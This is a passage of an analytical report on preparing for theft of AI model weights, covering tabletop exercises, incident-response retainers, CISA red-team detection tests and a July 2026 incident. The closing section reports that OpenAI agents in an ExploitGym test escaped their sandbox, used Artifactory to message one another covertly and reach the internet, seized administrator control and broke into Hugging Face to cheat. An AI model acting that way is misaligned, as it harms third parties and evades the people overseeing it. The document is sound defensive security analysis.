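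Developers also hold their own exercises. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Anthropic declined to comment. The article mainly covers how AI companies are preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophe, so it doesn't establish whether anyone at OpenAI has rehearsed a theft.

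No government, developer or research group appears to have published the results of an exercise centred on stolen weights. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed exercises on model theft among projects that someone should pursue. Developers may well run them privately, and they have good reason not to publish the results, because an honest after-action report would show a thief where the response is slow. Planners also have no public case on which to base an exercise, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

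### A suspected theft in five injects

An exercise on theft is fairly easy to write. Suppose a developer keeps a two-terabyte checkpoint on its own server and limits the server's outbound connection to 200 megabits per second. A full copy takes about 22 hours, and in every hour of delay the thief copies another 90 gigabytes, or 4.5% of the file. Only the facilitator knows that the copying began at 1 a.m. on a Saturday.

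| Time | New fact | Decision it forces | Answer that counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 a.m. | The server has sent 90 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address in an hour | Can the people on duty cut the connection before they know the cause? | "We'd ask the team that owns the server in the morning." |
| 2:45 a.m. | The log of who read which files on that server stops at 10 p.m. | Does the company declare an incident on incomplete evidence? | "Nothing shows that anyone opened the checkpoint, so we'd wait." |
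| 3:15 a.m. | The traffic comes from the account of a contractor, which also keeps a training run going | Does someone suspend the account, although the run may crash? | "We'd message the contractor and see what he says." |
| 4:00 a.m. | Similar traffic starts from a rented machine, and the cloud provider's support desk promises a reply within four hours | Who can reach a person at the provider, and what can the developer switch off itself? | "We've opened an urgent ticket." |
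| 8:30 a.m. | A journalist has heard that weights were stolen and will publish in an hour | Who speaks for the company, and what can they truthfully say? | "We have no evidence that any weights were taken." |

The first inject mostly tests authority. If the players cut the connection at 2:30 a.m., the thief has 135 gigabytes, about 7% of the file, compared with 720 gigabytes, or 36%, if they wait until 9 a.m. A team that won't cut off one server on this evidence would probably hesitate even more to cut off a whole cluster.

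The log could be missing because of a fault, or the intruder may have switched it off. Players can reasonably think a fault more likely, as long as they keep the connection cut while they check the network logs. They fail if they treat the missing log as proof that nothing happened.

In the third inject, either the contractor is the thief or somebody has stolen his password. Either way, a message to his account could warn the thief, and suspending the account is right and doesn't require accusing anyone. The scenario includes the training run to give the players a reason to hesitate, because the decision would be too easy if suspending the account had no downside.

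The rented machine gives a team that has answered well so far another problem to solve. It also tests whether the contract with the provider gives staff an emergency contact, which they cannot arrange at 4 a.m. If the second connection is as fast as the first, another 360 gigabytes would be lost during a four-hour wait. A good team would keep calling the provider while it revoked the keys that the machine uses and, if that failed, shut down its own rented servers.

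The answer to the journalist might be literally true, but it fails because the best evidence would have been in the log that stopped at 10 p.m. The developer could say that it is investigating an unauthorised transfer and does not yet know what was in it. The players should also have decided before the call whether to tell the police.

A functional version would use the same injects, but the analyst would actually phone the provider at 4 a.m. and an engineer would suspend a test account. In either version, the observers should record hesitation as well as decisions. If the engineer and the security lead each thought the other had to approve the first disconnection, the fix might be a written rule that the analyst on duty can cut any outbound connection for an hour without approval. The planners could repeat that inject three months later with different staff.

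### Do exercises improve the response to real incidents?

Researchers often sort the evidence on training by the four levels of the Kirkpatrick model: whether participants liked the training, whether they learned something, whether they later behaved differently, and whether the organisation got better results. A developer trying to stop a theft cares about the last two, which have the least evidence.

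*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviews exercises for ambulance crews and others who treat casualties before they reach hospital. From about 2,700 records, it found 13 eligible studies, with between 12 and 230 participants each where the studies gave a number. Only one was a randomised trial. Ten studies measured participants' reactions, ten measured learning, eight assessed performance during the exercise, two measured later behaviour, and three measured results; some studies measured more than one of these. The review mostly excluded cybersecurity exercises, so its findings apply to AI developers only by analogy.

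Manchester is a rare case of a real attack coming soon after an exercise. On 22 March 2017, 108 health staff, mainly commanders, practised using a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals in a tabletop exercise. A week later, the region held a real-time exercise about a bombing and shooting at the airport, with 187 simulated casualties. The real bombing came on 22 May. Skryabina and colleagues surveyed staff who had responded to that year's attacks, receiving 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester, and interviewed 21 people. Staff who had attended an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not, and most often credited knowing the plan and having recently practised something similar. They had also helped colleagues who hadn't taken part.

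Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. That seems too strong, because the survey measured how staff felt about their preparation and performance, not how quickly they treated patients. Staff were also not randomly assigned to the exercises, and commanders might have felt better prepared than other staff without any exercise. Still, the result is plausible, and it suggests that a developer should practise often, with scenarios close to the incident it fears. A company that held one exercise two years ago and has since doubled its staff may have few people left who remember it.

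The effects of cybersecurity exercises are also hard to measure. *AgentBnB* (2025) describes a browser version of *Backdoors & Breaches*, a card game for practising incident response, in which language models play some of the roles and coach the players. A small pilot with graduate students showed that the format was workable, but not that the students would later handle a breach better. The *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* concluded in 2023 that there was too little research to know whether the techniques for assessing disaster exercises are effective.

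An AI developer could produce better evidence than a hospital can, because security alerts are more common than bombings. It could pick half of its on-call staff at random, run the theft exercise with them, and compare how quickly the two groups escalate alerts over the next six months. This would measure how staff behave at work instead of how confident they feel, though it wouldn't prove that the trained group would stop a real theft.

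### When the facilitator supplies the alert

The main weakness of a tabletop exercise is that the facilitator's first inject tells the players something is wrong, for example that a server is sending data to an unfamiliar address. In a real theft, the software might never raise that alert, or it might sit in a long queue that nobody finishes. In *AI & Cyber*, the intruder's early moves take place in "concealed time", before the players begin. This is sensible if the aim is to practise crisis management, but the players' performance is then almost no evidence of whether they would have found the intruder.

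Talking through an incident also hides gaps in the logs. When a player says "we'd check the logs", the facilitator usually reads out what they contain, although the real logs may have expired or never existed. A stricter facilitator would ask the player to open the log for the date in question and show it to the observers.

Josephtlucas argues that defenders make their largest gains in detection. One reply in favor of tabletop exercises is that unclear authority often delays the response, and discussion is a good way to expose it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national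 crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also depended on what the model's developer chose to tell them. These were political decisions about misuse, and the planners had deliberately made the situation ambiguous, so the exercises can't show how often such delays happen in a company. But Gekker and colleagues also list clear authority to take disruptive action among the conditions for an effective response, and in July 2026 OpenAI decided not to stop an evaluation after an alert, so a working alarm is not always enough.

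The four-step chain shows when this reply is right. With its invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the developer stopped about 19% of thefts. It would stop 63% if exercises made escalation and action perfect, but only 30% if it perfected logging and alerts instead, so this developer would gain far more from practising decisions.

Against a patient state-backed group, the chance of an alert might be 0.1 instead of 0.7. Perfect decisions would then stop only 9% of thefts, because in the other 91% nobody would have anything to decide. The same exercise can therefore be very useful in preparing a developer for a careless insider and nearly useless in preparing it for the most capable thief, and the developer can't tell from a good performance which of them it is ready for.

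Planners can partly test detection by starting the exercise before the alert. They could insert traffic from a simulated theft into a day of real logs, give the logs to the analysts without comment, and see whether anyone finds it. The analysts would still know they were in an exercise and would probably look harder than usual. Only an unannounced live attack test avoids this problem.

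## What does a retained response firm add?

A developer with a retainer, meaning a contract with a response firm signed before any breach, has already done most of the work needed to bring in outside investigators. Without one, someone has to find a firm with free staff, agree a price, sign a confidentiality agreement and create accounts for people the developer has never met, all during a real theft. A tabletop exercise can miss this work, because the facilitator will usually let the investigators arrive once a player says "we'd call in outside investigators".

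### What the contract buys

A retainer typically sets how quickly the firm must respond, how many hours the client has prepaid, and the terms on which investigators may enter the client's systems. FBT Gibbons' *What's in your report?* describes one such contract, which litigation made public. In 2019, the bank Capital One arranged for 285 hours of support from Mandiant, a large response firm, which also agreed to write a detailed final report if a breach occurred. Six investigators working 12-hour days would use up those hours in four days.

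The firm can also do useful work before an incident. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that investigators who join early can learn the client's systems, install sensors and help with testing, and can then gather evidence much faster during a breach.

Outside help will often come too late to stop a fast theft. Suppose the contract promises investigators online within four hours, and the developer calls an hour after the copying starts. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief can copy a two-terabyte model in 4.4 hours, before the investigators log in. If the developer caps transfers at 200 megabits per second, the thief has a little under a quarter of the file when the investigators start. The developer's own staff still have to cut the connection, and the retainer mostly helps determine what the thief took.

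### What an AI developer has to settle first

The first problem is who may see the weights. Investigators often copy the whole disk of a compromised server and study the copy in their own lab. If the server holds a checkpoint, this moves the weights outside the developer's protection. Capturing the memory of a machine that runs the model has the same effect. The contract can require that such evidence stay on the developer's hardware. Investigators can usually identify a checkpoint from its name, size and digital fingerprint without opening it. For the rare exceptions, the contract should specify who may open it and who must approve.

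Investigators also need accounts that work on the training clusters. If they plan to install monitoring software there, the developer should test it before a breach, in case it crashes training runs. If the developer rents its hardware, it may be unable to grant access, so the rental contract should let the response firm deal with the provider directly. The developer should also ask whether the provider has retained the same firm, because the investigators would then have two clients who may blame each other.

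A response firm can sell more retainers than it could serve at once, because its clients rarely all have a breach in the same week. For example, a firm with 200 clients and 60 investigators who work in teams of six can handle ten serious incidents at a time. If a flaw in popular software hits 20 clients together, half of them wait or get a smaller team. One attack hit multiple companies in May 2026, when attackers put malware into TanStack npm, a common open-source library. The victims included OpenAI and the software company Grafana Labs, and both brought in outside firms. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) names Mandiant, which the company hired for an extra audit after finishing its own investigation. A developer should find out whether its agreed response time is a guarantee or only a target, and may want a second firm in reserve.

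### Why lawyers do the hiring

A company that suffers a breach may face lawsuits, and a frank report on its mistakes would help the plaintiffs. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* explains two protections under US law. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications for the purpose of legal advice, and it can extend to forensic specialists whose help the lawyer needs. Work-product protection covers documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Companies therefore often have an outside law firm hire the investigators and receive their findings. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites a CrowdStrike report that outside counsel directed 49% of the security company's investigations in 2020.

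Neither protection covers the underlying facts, so a court can still order a company to produce its logs. But raw logs are of limited use to someone who doesn't know the systems, and the company can withhold the investigators' analysis of the logs.

A retainer can weaken this protection. In July 2019, Capital One confirmed a breach that had exposed the data of 106 million applicants. Its outside lawyers then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for services the firm had already agreed to provide, according to JD Supra. The bank later shared Mandiant's report with many employees outside the legal department, and with auditors and regulators. A court ordered the bank to give the report to the plaintiffs. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the bank had failed to show that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation.

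Signing a contract before an incident makes investigators faster but also makes their work look like routine business, which Debevoise calls a Catch-22. It suggests separate agreements for routine and emergency work, payment from the legal budget, and parallel investigations, one for the lawyers and one for the engineers. In 2015, the retailer Target used parallel investigations to protect its lawyers' investigation from disclosure. In a later case, a court rejected the same argument because there was no evidence that the second firm had done any work on the incident.

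Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, and found that concerns about legal privilege change how incidents are investigated. Lawyers often insist on firms with little knowledge of the client's network, which loses much of the benefit of a retainer. They limit who may talk to the investigators or see the conclusions, and tell investigators not to recommend improvements. They increasingly ask for no final report. Interviews can't establish how common each practice is, but where these practices occur, the developer's own engineers may never learn which log was missing, and an assessor who arrives a year later may have no report to read.

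The legal risks may differ when someone steals model weights, because many of the best-known breach cases concern customers' personal data, and a thief could copy a model without touching any customer records. A developer that wants to sue the thief would also need to show its evidence in court. The developer's lawyers will probably still be cautious. After the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, 15 state attorneys general demanded more details from OpenAI and Alabama's issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported.

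The law firm Faegre Drinker, commenting on the Capital One order, thought the benefits of an ongoing relationship with a response firm probably outweigh the risk to legal protection. That seems right for weight theft in particular. Losing a lawsuit over a report is expensive, but if investigators spend the first two days learning the network, the developer may be unable to tell a government whether a dangerous model has been stolen.

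### Which firms have AI companies used?

OpenAI brought in outside investigators at least twice in 2026. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company "engaged a third-party digital forensics and incident response firm" during the May breach. It doesn't name the firm, and "engaged" could mean either signing a new contract or using an existing one.

OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion lists CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel". That wording doesn't show that a retainer existed before the incident. CrowdStrike's task was to validate key findings and help identify changes to technology, policies and procedures. On July 29, ten days after the alert that started the response, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had been working with CrowdStrike since the early days. So CrowdStrike started quickly, but a company as prominent as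 OpenAI could probably hire a firm within a day or two without a prior contract.

Hugging Face, the victim, also had help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, refers to "outside cybersecurity forensic specialists" who were investigating the incident and reviewing the company's security policies. It doesn't name them or indicate that there was an earlier agreement. The three accounts (two from OpenAI and one from Hugging Face) are compatible with a retainer but aren't evidence of one.

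CrowdStrike's involvement makes OpenAI's account of the July intrusion somewhat more credible. It is hard to say how much more, because "validate key findings" doesn't specify which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether it disagreed with any. CrowdStrike also has an obvious commercial reason not to embarrass OpenAI. In early September, CrowdStrike (2026) announced an expanded partnership to protect OpenAI's coding agents and put an OpenAI model on its own security platform. There is no indication that this affected the investigation.

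OpenAI also gave access to researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that their agreement covered the models' behaviour and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Their work is good evidence of what the models did but provides very little evidence of how well the responders performed.

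Companies can choose to be more open. After a breach in June 2026, the software company Klue gave CrowdStrike access to its systems, backups, logs and engineers, with no limits on scope. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) sets out the findings, though in Klue's words rather than CrowdStrike's. An AI developer would have to leave out more, since details of how an intruder reached the model weights could help another intruder.

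### When the investigators' tools refuse to work

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, which its team first tried to analyse by sending it to leading commercial AI models over the internet. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

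The disclosure doesn't name these models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Two weeks earlier, in a statement that The Stack quotes, Anthropic had acknowledged that it deliberately set its cybersecurity filters to catch some requests it knew were likely benign. That is a defensible choice for a public service, but it means investigators can expect refusals.

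The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The analysis also didn't send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company's systems. A developer investigating a weight theft would care even more about keeping its logs in-house, because they may show how to reach the weights, and the hosted model may belong to a competitor.

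OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access, which lets vetted defenders use its models with fewer restrictions, only after the two companies had connected the incidents. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported this on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had described its completed workaround. Trusted access may help in a future incident, but only with OpenAI's models. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), argued in a piece for the training organisation SANS that a tested model counts as a fallback but an exception process does not.

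A frontier developer can face this problem even though it has its own models. Wijk and colleagues ran into the cybersecurity filters while working at OpenAI's offices, until the company gave them a version without the filters. They also needed OpenAI to raise their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text) a minute. They analysed the intrusion using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in it. They saw no sign that the model lied to them but could not rule it out.

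Testing a model in advance has to cover how accurately it analyzes data, as well as whether it accepts the files. One of the agents that Wijk and colleagues used overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The developer and its response firm could run their chosen model on the logs of an old exercise, where they already know the answers, and count what it misses and what it makes up. They should do this on machines separate from the training cluster, which they may not be able to use during a real breach.

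### Would the investigators understand the systems?

No public figures show how many outside investigators know AI training systems. The number is probably small, since there are only a few frontier developers and no confirmed public case of weight theft to learn from. A developer that tests its models' hacking skills may legitimately have plenty of code that looks like malware, and an investigator new to its systems could spend days on it. According to Lee, Hugging Face's responders rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure partly because they couldn't distinguish the test's scattered code from real malware.

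Much of the job would still be familiar to an outside firm. The July intruders used leaked passwords, exploited unpatched flaws and misused administrator accounts, and a good cloud investigator has seen all three many times. Outsiders are more likely to need help judging whether a program that read a checkpoint was loading it normally, or which of several hundred checkpoints would be most valuable to a thief. An engineer from the training team who isn't a suspect can answer those questions.

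A signed contract shows that the developer has prepared, but it doesn't show how the firm would perform. To find out, the developer could use some of its prepaid hours for a trial. Staff would copy a large dummy file off a test cluster, call the firm's emergency number on a Sunday night and ask which file was taken, which account was used and where the file went. The developer would learn how long the answers took, and which accounts and logs the investigators asked for and couldn't get.

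## Does detection work when a red team attacks it?

A red team can attack a developer without warning the staff who are supposed to detect the attack. Unlike in a tabletop exercise, the detection software then has to raise the first alert, and an analyst busy with other work has to take it seriously. The best public results come from US government tests of organisations outside the AI industry, and most of the defenders did badly.

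### What a test of detection measures

Companies often buy penetration tests, in which testers look for vulnerabilities and list them for the company to fix. This helps prevent intrusions, but it doesn't show whether anyone would notice one. The security staff usually know about the test and aren't trying to catch the testers, who have little reason to avoid detection.

In a detection test, the red team has a goal, such as copying a dummy file as large as a real checkpoint out of the network. Only a few people at the company know about the test. CISA, which runs such tests for US organisations, calls them trusted agents. They can confirm that a suspicious event is part of the test, and they can halt the test if it endangers something important or a real intruder appears. The testers note the time of each step, and the company later compares their notes with its own logs, alerts and messages.

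In this invented example, the dummy file is two terabytes and leaves at 1 gigabit per second:

| Red team's step | Start | Logged | Alert | Escalated | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs in with a contractor's account | Monday, 10:00 a.m. | Yes | None | No | No |
| Opens a checkpoint folder that the contractor has never used | Monday, 2:20 p.m. | Yes | 2:22 p.m. | No, an analyst closed the alert | No |
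| Copies the dummy file to a less protected server | Monday, 9:00 p.m. | No | None | No | No |
| Sends the file out of the network | Tuesday, 3:00 a.m. | Yes | 3:10 a.m. | 4:40 a.m. | 5:05 a.m. |

The red team got 47% of the file before someone cut the connection. The alert took 10 minutes and the escalation took 90, so a faster alarm would have made little difference. The worst mistake came on Monday afternoon, when an analyst closed a correct alert more than 12 hours before any data left. A penetration test might have found the contractor's weak password, but it would have missed all of these problems.

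CISA usually adds a second phase in which the testers stop hiding and do things that should provoke a response, such as locking several administrators out of their accounts. If nobody reacts to these either, the testers' skill is unlikely to be the reason.

### What CISA's red teams found

In 2023, a CISA red team attacked a large federal agency without notice, imitating state hackers. After five months, the team told the agency's security centre about the attack, which the centre did not appear to be investigating. In 2022, CISA spent three months testing a large infrastructure operator that it described as having "a mature cyber posture". The operator did not detect the intrusion, but a login prompt that required a second proof of identity kept the team out of one sensitive system.

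In several cases, staff missed red-team activity that the software had detected. The federal agency's security software caught and quarantined several of the testers' tools, including the one that arrived in the first phishing email, but reading those alerts wasn't always part of the analysts' daily routine. The agency's system administrators also spent weeks looking into strange network behaviour without the security centre knowing about it.

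CISA found much the same at a government organisation whose results it published in August 2026. The testers, who had gained access to the security staff's email, saw low- and medium-severity alerts arrive and nobody respond, as Starks reported in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (2026). Thousands of false alarms, some with higher severity ratings, had made the real ones hard to spot. The analysts also had no escalation procedures and little authority to act, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). They dismissed one real alert as a false positive after failing to find out who owned the server.

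That last failure could easily happen at an AI developer, where research teams may set up machines quickly and abandon them. An up-to-date list of servers and their owners would help, and it costs much less than a new monitoring system.

The tests also included mock data thefts, which most closely resemble the theft of model weights. In the 2022 test, the red team sent a gigabyte of fake sensitive data to an outside system, and the operator reported no reaction. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test of another infrastructure operator, whose equipment probably blocked the first attempt to send a gigabyte. A second attempt succeeded, and staff didn't cut off the compromised machine until hours later. At the federal agency, a bug in one of the red team's tools produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's software didn't classify it as unusual.

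These amounts are small compared with a frontier model. Eight gigabytes is 0.4% of a two-terabyte checkpoint, and a developer whose alarms miss a one-gigabyte transfer may still detect a one-terabyte transfer. But if the afternoon lasted five hours, a thief who continued at the same rate day and night would have the whole checkpoint in about 52 days, and the red team had access for five months. A developer should therefore test detection with a dummy file the size of a real checkpoint, sent once quickly and once slowly.

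The federal agency would also have struggled to work out what a real thief had taken. It kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so logs from at least the first two months would have expired by the time the red team announced itself. To understand the full extent of the breach, the agency needed logs from individual machines, the internal network, outbound connections and logins. It had no procedure for taking affected servers offline to copy their disks without disrupting its work. A developer with a training run in progress would face the same difficulty.

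CISA tested the government organisation and a water utility at the same time, with similar methods. At the utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security team isolated their machines in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. Even the slowest response would be fast enough to stop most thefts of weights, because in 20 minutes at 1 gigabit per second a thief can copy only 150 gigabytes, or 7.5% of a two-terabyte file.

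The utility had caught the testers so early that its internal defences were still untested. CISA therefore switched to "assumed breach", in which the trusted agents give the red team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed. The testers then reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources before the defenders caught them again, on a machine that controls access to the industrial equipment. A team can evidently be excellent at spotting malicious emails and much weaker at spotting someone who is already inside. Spotting intruders who are already inside may matter more for an AI developer, because a dishonest employee or contractor already has internal access.

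*CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that CISA concluded that processes, communication and organisational structure matter as much as tools. The paired tests support this, since much of what went wrong at the government organisation happened after an alert. But two organisations can differ in many ways, and the tests can't show which difference was decisive.

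These tests cover five organisations, none of them an AI developer, and all but the federal agency had volunteered. CISA publishes few of its results and may choose the most instructive ones. The tests therefore can't be used to estimate how often a developer would miss a theft. They do show that an organisation with working alarms, a good reputation and a security centre can still take no notice of an intruder for months.

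### Closing the gaps together

In purple teaming, the red team and the defenders (the blue team) work together. The red team repeats a step that the defenders missed, and the two teams find out why they missed it. Perhaps the system never logged the step, or logged it without raising an alert, or raised an alert that nobody read. The defenders fix the problem, and the red team tries the step again.

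For the last three months of the federal test, CISA met the agency's technical staff every week but withheld details such as the names of the affected machines, so that the agency had to develop its own ways of finding the intruders. The staff responded faster to techniques they already knew, and their new alarms detected activity they had previously missed. They began reading security alerts every day. The agency also began checking for servers that sent unusual data to the internet, rebuilt several groups of servers from scratch and removed more than 30% of its service accounts (accounts for programs rather than people).

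*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a detection failure that was easy to fix. The red team created new accounts with full administrator rights, which should have triggered an alarm, but someone had switched the alarm off. The organisation switched it back on, the red team repeated the step, and the trusted agents sent a screenshot of the alert. An audit that checked only whether the organisation had such an alarm could have missed the problem. The screenshot proves that the alarm now works, but not that an analyst on an ordinary shift would have read the alert, because the trusted agents knew it was coming.

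Defenders can also become too used to one set of attackers. The federal agency regularly caught its internal red teams, whose techniques it knew, but CISA used different techniques and evaded nearly all of its detection. A developer that runs monthly tests with the same testers may see its scores improve mainly because its analysts have learned those testers' habits. It would do better to start with an unannounced test, follow it with purple teaming, and bring in different testers without warning some months later.

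### Regulators and the testing of banks

Financial regulators have made this kind of testing routine for large banks. The Bank of England launched a scheme called CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Both are threat-led, meaning specialists first study which attackers are likely to target the bank and how they operate, and the red team then imitates those attackers. The test takes place on the bank's live systems, and only a small control group at the bank knows about it.

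In the UK, regulators select the firms. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that authorities designate to take such a test, normally at least once every three years. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and a purple-teaming exercise follows. Supervisors see the findings and the firm's plan to fix the problems.

A supervised bank can't hide a bad result, and it can't choose an easy test, since the authority has to approve the scope. The public learns much less. The Bank of England publishes summaries of common weaknesses without naming firms, so a customer can't find out whether a particular bank noticed its testers. The same arrangement would be a reasonable compromise for AI developers, because a detailed public report could help a thief.

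Copying the scheme directly would be harder because people who test banks can imitate decades of known attacks, while no case of weight theft has been publicly confirmed. People planning a test of weight theft would depend on intelligence agencies to tell them what capable states are attempting. Gekker and colleagues recommend sharing this kind of classified information with developers, among other forms of cooperation.

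### What AI developers say about their own tests

AI companies mostly use the term "red teaming" for tests of a model's behaviour. Testers try to get a model to explain how to make a weapon, for example, or look for signs that it deceives its users. Developers publish many such results when they release a model, but a developer could do very well in these tests without being able to detect somebody copying the model's weights.

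Developers publish far less about attacks on their own networks. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy said the company expected its security audits to include periodic, independent tests by expert red-teamers. It did not say how often defenders noticed the testers. No frontier developer appears to have published a result comparable to CISA's, with a list of what the testers did and how the staff reacted to each step.

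OpenAI gave a fairly detailed plan in its technical report on the July 2026 intrusion. Its existing security and red-team staff are carrying out the first assessments, and the company is working towards "continuous agentic red teaming", in which AI agents attack its research systems with little human direction. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys like RAND's honeypots, and automated probers that regularly check whether the security controls still work. OpenAI doesn't give a schedule, say whether an outside firm will take part, or promise to publish the results.

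Constant automated testing could reveal within a day that an engineer has switched off an alarm, which an annual red team exercise might not find for months. But automated testing mainly covers the first two steps in the chain, logging and alerting. To test the other two, the company has to let some of the fake attacks reach the people on call, and doing that every night would exhaust them. Analysts who see a test alert every day may also start to assume that every alert is a test. One solution is to require them to treat each alert as real until a trusted agent tells them otherwise.

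AI agents can also be dangerous testers. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and broken into real systems. That October, CISA, the National Security Agency and a Department of Commerce centre issued voluntary guidance on environments for testing AI agents. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), the guidance advised developers to red-team their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, but to use AI systems only where an agent that exceeded its instructions couldn't harm critical systems. A cluster that holds model weights is surely critical, so OpenAI may need to try its automated attackers first on a copy of the cluster with dummy weights.

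OpenAI has set response targets that a red team could use to score its staff. Its monitors examine the written reasoning and actions of its AI agents, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An hour is quick by ordinary standards, but a thief with a 1-gigabit connection could copy 450 gigabytes in that time. The targets apply to AI agents that misbehave. A human thief leaves no written reasoning for the monitors to examine, and OpenAI gives no comparable deadline for alarms about its network.

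OpenAI also says that its current monitors, had they been running in July, would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company made the assessment after it knew what the attack looked like. It also doesn't show whether the security team would have acted on the alert.

In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI responded that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

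Johnson quotes critics who think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and who ask why the companies don't use established security firms. The criticism is partly unfair, since OpenAI did hire CrowdStrike after the July intrusion, and a conventional firm may know little about why a model misbehaves. It is stronger when applied to tests of a company's network, because someone who can interpret an AI agent's reasoning isn't necessarily good at imitating a foreign intelligence service.

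### Why few testers can imitate a state

Few people have the experience with foreign intelligence services that RAND wants in a red team at SL4, and many of them work for governments or have promised to keep their methods secret. The developer also has to trust them with details of its defences and, in some tests, an employee's login. It may also rule out firms that already work for a competitor.

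Governments have red teamers, but few to spare. CISA tests private organisations only when they ask. It lost contractors from its red team in 2025, though it denied having laid the team off. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that the agency ended six free security assessments for infrastructure operators in September 2026 because of its workload.

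There is no agreed definition of a top-tier test, so a developer can use the label for almost anything. Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work at Irregular, want the field to write specifications for these tests, and their experts ranked the idea highly for cost-effectiveness. The paper acknowledges that Irregular could profit from this. The idea still seems sound, because without a specification a buyer can't tell an expert test from a mediocre one until a real attack.

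Suppose a developer's analysts catch a good commercial red team in nine tests out of ten. The testers had perhaps eight weeks and a fixed budget, and their contract barred them from bribing employees, threatening anyone's family or tampering with a supplier's chips. A state can do all of these things and wait two years for the right moment. The nine successes are decent evidence that the analysts would catch criminals who work much like the testers, but very weak evidence that they would catch a state, whose methods may never trigger the alarms the testers set off.

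A failure to detect the red team is far more informative than a success. After achieving its main goals at the federal agency, CISA deliberately imitated less sophisticated attackers, hoping the defenders would notice, but they still didn't appear to investigate. Defenders who miss such a conspicuous intruder will almost certainly miss a state that is trying to hide. A developer that publishes a good result should therefore also disclose which attacker the red team imitated, how long it had and what it wasn't allowed to do.

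## How did OpenAI and Hugging Face respond to the intrusion of July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test.

The intrusion was much like an unannounced red-team test for the staff on duty, except that no trusted agent was there to call it off. OpenAI and Hugging Face have since published what they detected and how they responded, and OpenAI's account is probably the best public evidence of how a frontier developer reacts to alarms. However, the account relies largely on OpenAI's own statements, because METR and Redwood Research did not assess the response.

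### From the first sign to the shutdown

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents have to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access, but the agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted. In May, agents in earlier training runs began leaving files on Artifactory as messages to one another, and on May 26 agents first used the service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed an agent using Artifactory as a message board and some cases of forbidden internet access around the same time. The report doesn't identify the team or describe what it did next.

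On June 26, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network for openings. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

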